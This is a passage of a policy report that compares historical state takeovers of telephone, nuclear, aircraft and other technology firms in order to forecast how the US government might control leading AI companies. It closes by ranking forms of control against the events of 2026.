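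Ownership of the electricity industry explains later sales less well. Russia sold many other power stations in the 2000s but kept its reactors under Rosatom, which also makes nuclear warheads. Britain privatized most of its electricity industry in 1990 but had to keep its reactors because investors feared the cost of dismantling them. It sold the newer ones in 1996 as British Energy, which almost collapsed in 2002 and needed a government rescue. EDF bought the company in 2009 for about £12.5 billion, so the French state now has a controlling interest in Britain's working reactors.

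Sweden's nuclear industry has a similar mixture of owners. Uniper, the gas importer that the German government rescued in 2022, owns part of it. The rescue gave the German government an interest in Swedish reactors shortly before Germany closed its last nuclear plants.

### Fukushima and the rescue of Tokyo's utility

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. The plant belonged to the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a private utility that supplied Japan's largest urban area. Japanese law made the operator liable without limit, and TEPCO could not pay for the damage on its own. If it had gone bankrupt, its bondholders would have had priority over many of the accident's victims.

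On July 31, 2012, a government-backed fund put one trillion yen into TEPCO, Japan's largest nuclear operator. The fund received 50.11 percent of the voting rights and could convert other shares to raise this to more than two-thirds. TEPCO stayed on the stock market and its old shareholders kept a reduced stake, but the state now had control, so this was a full takeover by the definition used here. The government needed TEPCO to compensate the victims of the Fukushima accident, clean up the site and keep Tokyo supplied with electricity. As with Rolls-Royce in 1971, the owners had run out of money, but here the state's motives were entirely civilian. The state left Japan's other nuclear utilities privately owned.

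After Fukushima, Germany used regulation to end its nuclear power industry, which goes further than most nationalizations, but the companies kept ownership of the closed plants. In 2011 it ordered eight reactors to stay shut and set closing dates for the other nine, and it later agreed to pay four energy companies about €2.4 billion in compensation. The last three reactors stopped on April 15, 2023.

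### EDF returns to full state ownership

France sold part of EDF to private investors in 2005, at €32 a share for small shareholders, but the state always kept more than 80 percent. In 2022 EDF had to shut many reactors to check for cracks in their pipes, and its nuclear output fell to the lowest level in more than 30 years. The government also made it sell extra electricity cheaply to competitors to hold down household bills. EDF lost €17.9 billion that year. It claimed more than €8 billion in damages from the state.

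In July 2022 the French government announced that it would buy the remaining shares in EDF. It paid €12 a share, or about €9.7 billion, and completed the purchase in June 2023. The official aim was to help EDF carry out a large program of new reactors, which private investors were unlikely to finance without heavy state support.

The French government already controlled EDF when it bought the last 16 percent or so of the company, which news reports called a nationalization. The purchase mainly removed shareholders who could object when ministers put low bills or new reactors ahead of profits. A forecaster should therefore not count it as a new takeover alongside TEPCO's.

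### National institutions and base rates

Britain, France and Sweden all took over private telephone networks and kept them for decades, and Japan took over its largest nuclear operator. The United States took over its telephones for a single year and never nationalized its private power reactors. A base rate drawn from American cases alone would suggest that lasting takeovers of telephones and civil reactors hardly ever happen, so it would have been a poor guide to what the other four countries did.

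One reason for the difference is that the United States regulated private monopolies. American states had commissions that could set telephone and electricity rates, so customers could ask for lower prices without asking the government to buy the company. The economic historian Robert Millward, whom Janson and Yoo cite, attributes public ownership in Europe partly to governments' unwillingness to regulate private monopolies at arm's length.

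States have also taken over technologies without a military motive. Britain did so to improve its telephone service, and Japan did so to deal with a nuclear accident. The American telephone takeover had an official military justification, and it was the shortest of them all. Wars may still make takeovers more likely, but a forecaster who looks only for military reasons will miss many takeovers.

These countries did not decide independently. Burleson cited Europe's post office telephone systems to argue for an American takeover, and the later sales of telephone companies followed a worldwide trend toward privatization. Their decisions are still a better guide than the American record to what France or China might do with a leading AI company.

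## Which conditions go with a takeover

National institutions help explain why Britain took over its telephones permanently and the United States did not, but they cannot explain why the US government briefly took over its telephones and radio stations and never took over a chipmaker. The table compares 18 cases to help identify other conditions.

| Case | Control at origin | Later takeover | Main form of control | How long it lasted |
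|---|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear weapons and fuel | State | No | State ownership, private operators | Weapons since 1942; compulsory ownership of fuel 1946–1964 |
| US space launch | State | No | State-run launches, then purchase | Mostly state-run until the late 1980s |
| Internet | State | No | State funding, private operators | 1969–1995 |
| GPS | State | No | State ownership, open signal | Since 1973 |
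| US cryptography | State | No | Secrecy orders, export controls | Export controls mostly relaxed by 2000 |
| US communications satellites | Private | No | Chartered corporation | 1962–2000 |
| US synthetic rubber | Private patents, state-built plants | No | Contractor-operated plants | 1942–1955 |
| US computers | Mixed | No | Contract and purchase | Heavy dependence until the early 1960s |
| US semiconductors | Private | No | Purchase | State the main customer until the mid-1960s |
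| US biotechnology | Universities with federal grants | No | Grant conditions, regulation | Since 1976 |
| Canadian uranium (Eldorado) | Private | 1944 | State ownership | 44 years |
| French airframe makers | Private | 1936–37 | State majority shareholding | About 60 years |
| British jet engines (Power Jets) | Private | 1944 | State ownership | Never returned |
| Rolls-Royce | Private | 1971 | State ownership | 16 years |
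| US radio | Private | 1917 | Wartime seizure, some purchase | Under 3 years for the seized stations |
| US telephones | Private | 1918 | Wartime control | 1 year |
| British telephones | Private | 1896–1912 | State ownership | Until 1984 |
| Tokyo's nuclear utility (TEPCO) | Private | 2012 | State majority of votes | Since 2012 |

Nuclear weapons, space launch, the internet, GPS and cryptography began under state control, so governments had little to take over. Companies or universities held at least part of the other 13 technologies, and governments took over eight of those.

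### War and military importance

Seven of the 13 cases with private owners date from a world war or the rearmament before it: Canadian uranium, French aircraft, Power Jets, American radio, American telephones, synthetic rubber and computers. Governments took over five of those seven, or 71 percent. Of the other six, they took over Rolls-Royce, British telephones and TEPCO, or 50 percent. The higher wartime rate depends on what counts as war. *Will the US government control the first AGI?*, the study behind the 28 percent estimate, treats the Cold War as wartime, which would move satellites, semiconductors, biotechnology and Rolls-Royce into the wartime group. Governments would then have taken over 6 of 11 technologies in wartime and both of the remaining two in peacetime, making the peacetime rate higher.

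War caused some of the takeovers. Congress is unlikely to have let the Post Office run AT&T in 1918 without one. But the Second World War was a greater emergency for the United States, and the government still left the rubber and computer companies with their owners, who were willing to do the work under contract. Britain also kept most of its aircraft makers private while fighting for its survival. War gives a government emergency powers and a reason to use them, but that reason is weaker if companies are already making what the government needs.

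Military importance is not enough to bring about a takeover. The US government bought every integrated circuit sold in 1962 and put chips in its nuclear missiles, yet it never nationalized a chipmaker. Britain's takeover of the telephones shows that military importance is not necessary either.

### Foreign owners and scarce inputs

Foreign ownership looks important in American radio, where the navy feared British control, but the navy also seized American-owned stations. American Marconi tried during the war to present itself as substantially American. But when the US Shipping Board demanded a sworn statement that US citizens owned more than half the stock, the company could not provide one, according to a chapter of Howeth's history on the website Early Radio History. Navy Radio's *Engineering Bureau WWI* lists the high-power stations the navy took when war was declared. They include Marconi's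 stations, a German-owned one on Long Island, and three belonging to Federal Telegraph, an American company.

In the other seven takeovers, the owners were mainly domestic. The US government usually responded to an unwelcome foreign owner by finding an American one. GE bought out British Marconi in 1919, and National Semiconductor bought Fairchild in 1987 after officials had opposed its sale to Fujitsu. The developing countries in Kobrin's count did expropriate foreign-owned firms, but many of those firms were in mining and oil. For advanced technology in rich countries, foreign ownership seems to make a forced sale more likely than nationalization.

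The American nuclear monopoly and Canada's purchase of Eldorado both centered on a scarce input that officials could guard. None of the other seven takeovers depended on one, except perhaps radio, where frequencies were scarce but licensing later proved enough. Advanced chips are also hard to make and easy to track, and the US government has controlled them through export licenses. A scarce input makes control more effective once a government wants it. Officials lost control of cryptography partly because it had no such input.

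### Markets, costs and failing companies

A large civilian market seems to protect companies from takeover in some industries and expose them to it in others. Chipmakers and computer companies found so many private customers that the armed forces lost most of their influence over these companies. Telephones also had a large civilian market, but in Britain customer dissatisfaction was part of the reason for the takeover. Competition may explain the difference, because a buyer who disliked one company's computer could choose another, while most telephone subscribers who disliked their service could only complain to the government.

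High costs help explain why governments build new facilities, but they are less useful for explaining why governments take over existing ones. Few companies could have paid for Oak Ridge, and none would have paid for 51 rubber plants in the middle of a war. AT&T, however, could afford a communications satellite, and COMSAT raised $200 million from investors. A high purchase price can also prevent a takeover, as it did for the French engine maker Gnome et Rhône in 1937.

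Company failure is more closely linked to takeovers. Rolls-Royce and TEPCO had run out of money, and Power Jets depended on the government for nearly all of its income. But Eckert and Mauchly's computer company was in much the same position as Power Jets, and the US government let Remington Rand buy it. When SpaceX was almost bankrupt in 2008, NASA gave it a contract. Failure is most likely to lead to a takeover when the public needs the company to keep operating and no private buyer will take on its debts. Failure cannot explain the takeover of AT&T, which was doing well, or of Eldorado, which was profitable.

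### National tradition and weaker tools

All seven privately owned American technologies in the table either stayed private or returned mostly to private hands within three years. All six foreign cases were lasting takeovers. This contrast is exaggerated, since the foreign cases were included because they were takeovers. Other foreign companies stayed private, including Bell Canada, most British aircraft makers and Japan's other nuclear utilities.

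Tradition is also a vague explanation, since a country's tradition consists partly of the decisions it is meant to explain. Congress paid $30,000 for the first American telegraph line in 1843 and put it under the Post Office in 1845, but let it pass into private hands in 1847, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lesson 3*. If Congress had kept the line, Americans might have seen the telephone as a natural job for the Post Office, as many Europeans did. The American states' rate-setting commissions are a more specific explanation.

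Governments may therefore avoid takeovers when weaker tools are enough. The armed forces protected themselves against unreliable chipmakers by requiring a second supplier. But in France, the air minister thought his budget was too small to force mergers through contracts, so he chose state ownership instead.

This explanation easily becomes circular if we assume that weaker tools were enough whenever a government did not take over an industry. A fair test needs evidence of what officials thought before they decided, which exists for the French case. The British telephone case counts against the explanation because the Post Office bought the telephone companies even though it already licensed them and could have tightened their terms.

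### How much a few cases can show

Political scientists call this kind of work the comparative method, which David Collier (1993) defines in *The Comparative Method* as the systematic analysis of a small number of cases. Its main difficulty is that possible explanations often outnumber the cases available to test them. Eight yes-or-no conditions can combine in 2⁸, or 256, ways. Thirteen cases can cover at most 13 of these combinations, or about 5 percent, and nobody can observe what would have happened under the rest.

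With so few cases, a condition can also fit by chance. Suppose a coin toss decided whether a condition was present in each of the 13 cases, and a takeover was predicted wherever it was. The chance of being right in at least ten cases would be 378 in 8,192, or 4.6 percent. With eight such conditions, the chance that at least one would do this well is 1 − (1 − 0.046)⁸, or about 31 percent. This rises to about 54 percent if a condition may count either for or against a takeover, as a large civilian market can. Real conditions are not independent coin tosses, but the calculation shows that a good fit is weak evidence.

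Researchers have a similar dispute about qualitative comparative analysis, which uses Boolean algebra to find which combinations of conditions go with an outcome. Many fear that it will find explanations even in random data if there are too many conditions for the number of cases, and some use published tables of safe ratios. Mkrtchyan and Thiem argue that this fear and the tables are mistaken. Even if they are right about the technique, their argument does not help an informal comparison, in which the same person chooses the cases, the conditions and the scoring.

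Collier discusses three remedies that the political scientist Arend Lijphart proposed in 1971. One is to add cases, which would help but can also stretch a concept until it means little. For example, counting the government's Intel shares as a takeover would add a case but make the word "takeover" less useful.

Another remedy is to compare cases that are alike in most respects. Power Jets can be compared with Eckert and Mauchly's company, and France with Britain. France and Britain faced the same German threat in the late 1930s, but French aircraft makers had resisted mergers for years, and a new French government had promised to nationalize the war industries. These pairs are more informative than the overall totals, although the cases in each pair still differ in several ways.

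The third remedy is to use fewer explanations, for example by combining several into one. Cost, company failure and weaker tools could be combined because all three bear on whether the government could get what it needed while leaving the owners in charge.

None of these remedies corrects for cases chosen because of their outcomes. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes retested three well-known comparative politics studies using cases selected without regard to the outcome, and the conclusions changed each time. The table has the same selection bias, so its eight takeovers in 13 famous cases are not a base rate of 62 percent.

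### Leung's model of states, firms and researchers

Jade Leung's 2019 Oxford doctoral thesis, *Who Will Govern Artificial Intelligence?*, proposes a theory that makes its predictions in advance, so it is harder to adjust afterwards to fit any outcome. The theory covers strategic general-purpose technologies, which have many uses, great economic value and important effects on national security.

Leung's model has three phases. In the first, a technology's commercial value is uncertain, so the state pays for much of the research. Companies then turn the research into products, provide more of the money and do more of the innovation. In the last phase, a few large companies dominate the market and their conflict with the state grows, often after an accident or misuse of the technology. Leung assumes that the state always wants economic growth, military leadership and protection from risks, while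 companies want profit and researchers want to pursue research.

From this Leung derives seven predictions about how relations change as a technology matures:

- The state relies more on companies' technology.
- The state tries harder to stop companies from spreading the technology abroad.
- Companies face more public criticism for selling to the state.
- The state does less to support researchers.
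- The state does more to restrict the spread of researchers' knowledge.
- Companies support researchers more.
- Researchers clash more with companies over ethics.

Leung checked these predictions against the American history of aerospace, biotechnology and cryptography. By Leung's own scoring, 16 of the 21 results fit. Three of the five failures were in aerospace, where the state remained an indispensable customer, most researchers worked for the government or its suppliers, and the public expected companies to serve the armed forces. Only cryptography companies faced the predicted criticism for selling to the state, and only biotechnology researchers clashed with companies over ethics.

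The state's goals also changed more than Leung had assumed. Military leadership and protection from risks became more important in biotechnology, which began as a civilian technology, while economic growth became more important in cryptography, which began as a military one. Leung concludes that a better model would account for whether a technology has military origins, whether the state is an essential customer, and whether a company is visible enough for the public to criticize it.

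Leung used the same cases to refine the model, so this is not a fully independent test. Collier distinguishes testing a theory from showing that it helps make sense of a set of cases, and Leung's work partly does the second. The choice of cases also matters, because Leung considered seven technologies and left out nuclear technology, partly because it had too few uses, and microprocessors, which scored low for security. These exclusions removed the clearest state monopoly and one of the best examples of a military technology that stayed private.

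Leung's model fits the American technologies in the table fairly well. The government came to rely on companies for chips, computers and rocket launches, and it turned to export controls. But the model predicts only that conflict will grow, not who will win. Leung counts cryptography as a success for the prediction about stopping the spread of technology, even though companies largely won the fight over export controls. The model also does not cover a state taking over a mature company, as Britain did with Rolls-Royce. It helps explain why the United States seldom needed a takeover, but it cannot predict when one will happen.

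### Ding and Dafoe's formula

Another approach is to ask which technologies deserve a government's attention in the first place. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, propose a formula:

strategic level = importance × externality × "nationalization"

Importance is the asset's economic or military value. An externality is a benefit or cost to others that the company or military service making a decision does not fully consider. "Nationalization" here means how much the externality helps or harms one country relative to its rivals, not state ownership. Basic medical research scores low on nationalization because its benefits spread easily to every country.

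Ding and Dafoe multiply the three factors because an asset must have all three to be strategic. If each factor is scored from 0 to 1, an asset scoring 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9 has a strategic level of about 0.08, while one scoring 0.6 on all three has about 0.22. Adding the scores would reverse the ranking. The M240 machine gun is important to an army but so easy to make or buy that Ding and Dafoe do not consider it strategic.

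They describe three kinds of externality. The first comes from high barriers to entry, as with aircraft engines, where a country that falls behind struggles to catch up. The second is a benefit that spreads through the national economy or armed forces, as with railroads in the nineteenth century. The third is dependence on a supplier that could be cut off. In the First World War, a British blockade kept Germany from importing Chilean nitrates, which it needed for explosives and which made up almost 80 percent of the world's supply.

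A high score does not predict state ownership. Chips have all three externalities, yet the US government never took over a chipmaker. Ding and Dafoe also classify recombinant DNA technology as strategic from 1980, the year the Supreme Court and Congress both encouraged private ownership in biotechnology. State ownership can also lower the score. Nuclear weapons might score low despite their enormous importance, because the states that own them may already take all the externalities into account.

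This limits how forecasters can use the formula, but it does not make the formula wrong. Ding and Dafoe wanted to help officials decide what to pay attention to, and they do not claim to have tested causes systematically. Their main case study, of American rivalry with Japan in the 1980s, shows how badly officials could misjudge what needed attention. In 1986 the government negotiated limits on imports of machine tools in general, although only some types came mainly from Japan. It also overlooked its dependence on Avtex, the only producer of a rayon fiber needed for missiles and rockets, until the company announced in 1988 that it was closing.

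Avtex was failing and the armed forces could not quickly replace its product, but the government did not take it over. Instead, officials and the aerospace industry negotiated a deal to keep it open. Avtex is a useful counterexample to Rolls-Royce, though few people would think to include it in a list of famous cases.

### Seizure, purchase and how long control lasts

In seven of the 13 cases with private owners, the government took over only temporarily or not at all. It took over American radio and telephones temporarily, and in the other five cases it controlled the technology through a chartered company, contractor-operated plants, contracts, purchases, or rules and grants. The remaining six cases were lasting takeovers, but private investors kept a third of the shares in the first French aircraft companies, and TEPCO stayed on the stock market.

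How a government acquired control seems to predict well how long it kept it. In all six lasting takeovers, the state bought or otherwise acquired shares or assets. In the American telephone takeover, the companies still owned their networks and regained control when the government left. Both outcomes occurred in American radio. The navy returned the stations it had seized but, according to Aitken and Howeth, kept most of the coastal stations it had bought. The country, the technology and the war were the same, so they cannot explain the difference.

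The method depends partly on the motive, because a government that wants permanent control will try to buy. But the navy secretary and the postmaster general, who ran the American takeovers, also wanted permanent control. Both asked Congress for public ownership, and Congress refused, leaving them with emergency powers that ended with the emergency.

The combined explanation is that governments take over companies when they cannot get what they need from the existing owners. It arguably fits ten of the 13 cases, including Eldorado, the French aircraft makers, Rolls-Royce, British telephones, TEPCO and the five cases without a takeover. The best of eight random conditions would do at least as well about a third of the time. The three exceptions are Power Jets and the two American wartime takeovers. This explanation, too, does better if only lasting takeovers count, because the American cases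 then fit and the total rises to 12. This is encouraging, but redefining the outcome after seeing the cases can usually improve the fit, so the explanation needs testing on companies outside the table.

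## From the Manhattan Project analogy to a forecast for AI

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in the essay *Situational Awareness* that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. Aschenbrenner expected officials to treat AGI like the atomic bomb once they saw what it could do, and asked readers to imagine leaving the bomb to a company like Uber. That November the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended developing AGI through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project.

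Both proposals gave private companies a larger role than the Manhattan Project comparison suggests. The commission wanted long contracts for AI, cloud and data center companies and the highest military priority for their supplies. Aschenbrenner thought the companies might keep their owners and work with the government as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. But Aschenbrenner also expected the leading researchers to move to a secure site and work, in practice, for the national security state. That would be a takeover under this report's definition, even if the companies' ownership did not change.

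### How far AI resembles the bomb project

| | Atomic bomb, 1942–1945 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who started it | Government, after early academic research | Private companies, after partly public research |
| Existing market | None | Large, with several competing suppliers |
| Scarce input | Enriched uranium and plutonium | Advanced chips |
| Secrecy | The whole project was secret | Products are public, but companies guard their best models |
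| Private capital | Very little | Hundreds of billions of dollars |

The Manhattan Project created a new industry, so it is a better precedent for a new government AI project than for the seizure of an AI company. Grogan (2026) points out in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that defense grants, the National Science Foundation and public universities paid for much early AI research. But unlike researchers on the Manhattan Project, these AI researchers did not have to hand over their inventions to the government, so the funding gives it no ownership of today's models.

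The bomb project also had no customers. In *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd put the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at $100 billion by July 2026. A government that took over either company would have to keep serving its customers or explain why it had stopped.

The purchase price would be another obstacle. The Manhattan Project cost about 0.75 percent of one year's GDP, and the same share would be around $230 billion today. Investors valued Anthropic alone at $380 billion in February 2026. Grogan considers such figures inflated, because the cloud companies that invest in AI developers also sell them computing and so profit when the developers spend more. Even at half that valuation, Anthropic would have cost the government almost as much, relative to GDP, as the Manhattan Project did.

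Chips are the closest match to uranium. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history and finds that many propose controlling chips as governments control bomb material. But chips give off no radiation and are harder to detect. Also, unlike plutonium, a trained model can be copied by anyone who obtains it, even without the chips that trained it.

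Secrecy would probably delay rivals less than the bomb project's defenders hope. Ord's study of that project argues that even with security as tight as at Los Alamos, the main ideas would leak and rivals would stay close behind. The gap between freely downloadable models and the best commercial ones is already small, though Grogan went too far in writing in March 2026 that it had closed. InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026) summarizes an article by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, who think Chinese open models may be only a few months behind. Taking over every leading American developer might therefore give the government a monopoly for less than a year.

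Defenders of the analogy can reply that a technology's stakes matter more than its origins. A government might leave computers to private companies because a computer cannot destroy a city, but refuse to leave them a technology that could help someone destroy one. Defenders can add that control is feasible because only a few companies can train the best models, and those companies need huge data centers that nobody can hide.

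This reply correctly explains why officials would want a say over dangerous models and how they could get one, but high stakes have not always led to state ownership. An engineered virus could kill a great many people, and the US government controls that risk through licenses and grant conditions. Even in the nuclear industry, the government kept the warheads but let private companies own reactors and fuel, even though these were just as dangerous as before.

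Hatz argues that the nuclear analogy is useful despite the differences between AI and nuclear weapons, because it lets researchers borrow concepts such as deterrence, learn from policies that failed, and discuss ambitious proposals more easily. These uses don't require AI to resemble the bomb closely, but forecasting does, because a base rate is only informative if the past cases are similar to the new one. Hatz's defense therefore gives little support to predictions that states will take over AI.

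The analogy could still make a takeover more likely by changing how officials think. The Cairo Review warns that company leaders who compare AI to nuclear weapons strengthen the case for exceptional state powers over their own companies. Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects the comparison, arguing that his company's chips have many civilian uses, but Nvidia also has an interest in avoiding weapons-style controls.

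### Two sweeping readings of history

Grogan makes a broader claim than Aschenbrenner, that every dual-use technology that substantially changed the balance of state power came under government authority "in national security applications", regardless of who invented it. Grogan's examples include nuclear technology, the internet, space launch, telecommunications and cryptography.

Because the claim is limited to national security applications, it is nearly true by definition if it means that armed forces decide how to use their own weapons and networks. If it means that governments get what they want from the companies that supply them, the record contradicts it. The Department of Defense struggled to interest chipmakers in its needs in the 1980s, and it now depends heavily on SpaceX. Cryptography is an especially poor example. The government employed nearly all the country's cryptographers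 until the 1970s, and the Clipper chip was voluntary and failed, yet Grogan describes cryptography as a commercial technology on which the government imposed mandatory access to keys.

Grogan's prediction that AI will split into a public branch and a classified one has much better support. The military got its own computer network in 1983, GPS has a separate service for the armed forces, and the NSA still does secret research in cryptography, a field it no longer controls. A classified branch of AI could grow very large without the government taking over any company.

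Adam Thierer draws the opposite conclusion from the same history. In a June 2026 essay for the R Street Institute, he argues that government ownership or central control of important technologies has endangered competition, innovation and free speech. GPS alone refutes the stronger claim, sometimes made by opponents of nationalization, that state ownership reliably fails. The Manhattan Project also achieved its aim, and France's national aircraft companies increased production rapidly once they had money and orders.

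Real evidence supports Thierer's more careful version. Studies of privatization mostly found that companies became more efficient after governments sold them, the Space Shuttle lost money on every commercial customer, and the postwar rubber research program produced little. But much of Thierer's own evidence concerns regulation. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, controlled airline routes and fares but did not own the airlines. Such cases cannot show that ownership does worse than the general regulations Thierer recommends instead.

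State-owned systems have done best when the government was the main customer and knew what it wanted, as with bombs, wartime rubber and navigation satellites, and worse when they had to keep up with changing private demand. Most of AI's customers are private and its products change every few months, so Thierer's warning applies more to a takeover of an AI company than to a government project with a narrow military purpose.

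### Scoring AI on the conditions for a takeover

The comparison of 18 technologies suggested several conditions that may affect whether a government takes over private companies. The table applies them to the leading American AI developers.

| Condition | Position in late 2026 | Effect on the chance of a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | None | Lowers it for now |
| Military importance | High | Raises it somewhat |
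| Foreign owners | Leading developers are American | Little effect |
| Scarce input | Advanced chips | Makes control easier |
| Civilian market | Large and competitive | Lowers it |
| Purchase price | Hundreds of billions of dollars for a leading firm | Lowers it |
| Company failure | No leading developer has collapsed | Lowers it for now |
| Weaker tools | Many available | Lowers it while they work |
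| National tradition | The US has rarely kept private technology companies | Lowers it |

AI's military importance is no longer speculative. Grogan cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude during an operation in Venezuela in January 2026. By June, according to the Cairo Review, the NSA was reportedly using Anthropic's more powerful Mythos model to find weaknesses in Chinese networks. But the history of chips suggests that military importance alone does not lead to a state takeover.

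Adding up the rows would be a mistake because the conditions overlap and the record is too small to show how much each one matters. It is more useful to ask which conditions could change quickly. A war could start within a few weeks, and a company could refuse just as suddenly to do something the government considered essential. A competitive market and a high purchase price are unlikely to disappear that quickly unless investors panic.

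The government also has to consider what else a company owns. xAI is now part of SpaceX, so an attempt to take over xAI would also involve the country's main launch company.

### Which forms of control the record supports

In the table, 1 marks the form of control with the most support from the historical record and 7 the one with the least. The ranking applies to the United States. The peacetime column assumes the leading firms are solvent.

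| Form of control | Peace | Great-power war | Failure of a leading firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract and purchase | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Regulation, including export controls | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Minority shareholding | 3 | 7 | 4 |
| New government-owned facilities with private operators | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Brokered sale, private monopoly or chartered company | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| Temporary control of an existing firm | 6 | 4 | 5 |
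| Lasting state ownership of an existing firm | 7 | 5 | 3 |

The order is a judgment, and neighboring places could easily change. The difference between the top and bottom of each column is more reliable.

In peacetime, the American record strongly favors government purchases, as with chips and rocket launches, and regulation, as with encryption and biology. Government minority stakes in companies rank third, mainly because of recent cases such as Intel. New government computing centers are plausible for classified work, but private companies are already building data centers at their own expense, so officials have less reason to fund them than they had to fund synthetic rubber plants.

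A war with China would make stronger measures much more likely, but the experience of the Second World War suggests that the government would still try contracts first. A company that refused military work would be at much greater risk of a takeover than one that cooperated. The radio and telephone takeovers of the First World War suggest that government control would be temporary. If the government took control under emergency powers, it would probably have to give the company back unless it had bought the assets or persuaded Congress to make the arrangement permanent.

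If a leading firm failed, officials would probably look for a private buyer. Remington Rand rescued Eckert and Mauchly's computer company, and National Semiconductor bought Fairchild. The natural buyers for AI developers are the cloud companies that already own parts of them. Grogan reports that Amazon's stake in Anthropic had reached $60.6 billion by February 2026 and that Microsoft had invested about $13 billion in OpenAI. Antitrust officials might object to such a sale, though perhaps less if the alternative were bankruptcy.

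State ownership becomes the leading possibility if no buyer appears and the government cannot do without the company, as with Rolls-Royce and Tokyo's nuclear utility. Schneier and Sanders propose nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove commercially unviable, arguing that the laboratories would still be valuable to the public. A general collapse in AI investment could cause a laboratory to fail and weaken its possible buyers at the same time. Even then, most of its customers could switch to another model, whereas the Royal Air Force could not quickly replace its Rolls-Royce engines. The case for a rescue would be strongest if the armed forces had built important systems around one company's model.

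### How the ranking fits the events of 2026

Anyone who ranks these forms of control today knows what happened in 2026, so that year's events cannot properly confirm the ranking. They could still count against it, and the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic comes closest to doing so.

The Pentagon wanted permission to use Claude for every lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. By Grogan's account, the Pentagon gave the company until 5:01 p.m. on February 27 to agree. If Anthropic refused, the government would either label it a supply chain risk or compel it to cooperate under the Defense Production Act. The government labeled it a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its products.

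The courts have since disagreed about the label. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government and called the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted that the Pentagon had reason to fear Anthropic might alter Claude to block military uses (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The dissenting judge did not think the law covered a contractor that was open about its restrictions (ABC News, 2026, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*). The California ruling remains in effect.

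The government therefore used its position as a customer to punish Anthropic and did not take the company over. This fits the ranking, since other companies were willing to sell to the Pentagon. But the government threatened to use the Defense Production Act in peacetime, over two contract terms, which suggests that compulsion is more readily available than the peacetime column implies. Grogan also reports that officials were drafting procurement rules that would require AI suppliers to grant irrevocable rights for any lawful government use. Such rules would settle future disputes in the government's favor without giving it control over what companies sell to others.

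The June executive order was milder. It set up a voluntary system that gives the government access to new models for up to 30 days before their release to selected partners. Officials would use classified tests of cyber abilities to decide which models were covered. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* quotes a clause that rules out reading this part of the order as authority for mandatory licensing. President Trump had withdrawn an earlier version over worries about American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reports that an official has since said the system is final.

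The order still marked a change for an administration that had favored leaving AI companies alone. It gave the NSA and the Treasury central roles in oversight (Austin and Barsky, 2026). In a separate memo that month, the administration told national security agencies to work more closely with AI companies and to protect their models and data centers from foreign adversaries (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*).

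The temporary restriction on Fable 5 went beyond anything in the order. The Cairo Review cites reports that Amazon's cloud business told officials about a possible way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic thought the problem was too limited to justify broad restrictions. Officials, Anthropic and Amazon seem to have improvised a process because it was unclear who had the authority to decide. The episode supports the argument that AI is easier to control when only a few companies own the data centers, since a cloud company can report a developer to the government and could cut off its computing.

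Talks about the federal government taking shares in AI companies have so far had little result. Thierer cites reports that senior officials held preliminary talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or part of their profits. Sam Altman has suggested a five percent stake, which Moon says would go to US sovereign funds. At Anthropic's February valuation, five percent of the company would have been worth about $19 billion, roughly twice what the government paid for its Intel shares. Such a stake would bring little control without special voting rights. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the government to own half of the large AI companies, which would probably be a takeover.

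The administration then turned to voluntary promises. On September 29 Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to review the auditors' findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. The accord left open the possibility of making the steps law.

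Days later Trump created a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Its other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). The task force has no statutory powers (Stan, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, 2026). It may let the industry set up its own standards body, according to Daws (*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force*, 2026).

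The task force adopted its charter on October 15, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the first meeting did not discuss new laws. But the task force is building a system for companies to report security breaches and other incidents, and its leaders warned they would not tolerate late reports.

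Calls for nationalization continued at the end of October, when Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, called AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. According to the newest reports, the NSA has asked AI companies to pause cryptographic research, so officials are seeking influence over private research without buying any shares.

By early December 2026 the government had not taken a controlling stake in a leading AI developer or put officials in charge of one, which fits the peacetime column. The ranking is less accurate on regulation, which in past cases usually meant statutes, licenses or published rules. Much of the pressure in 2026 came through requests, threats and promises with uncertain legal force. It resembled the navy's appeal to General Electric in 1919, which gave the navy no lasting control of RCA. Officials who want lasting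 control of AI companies will probably need Congress to act.

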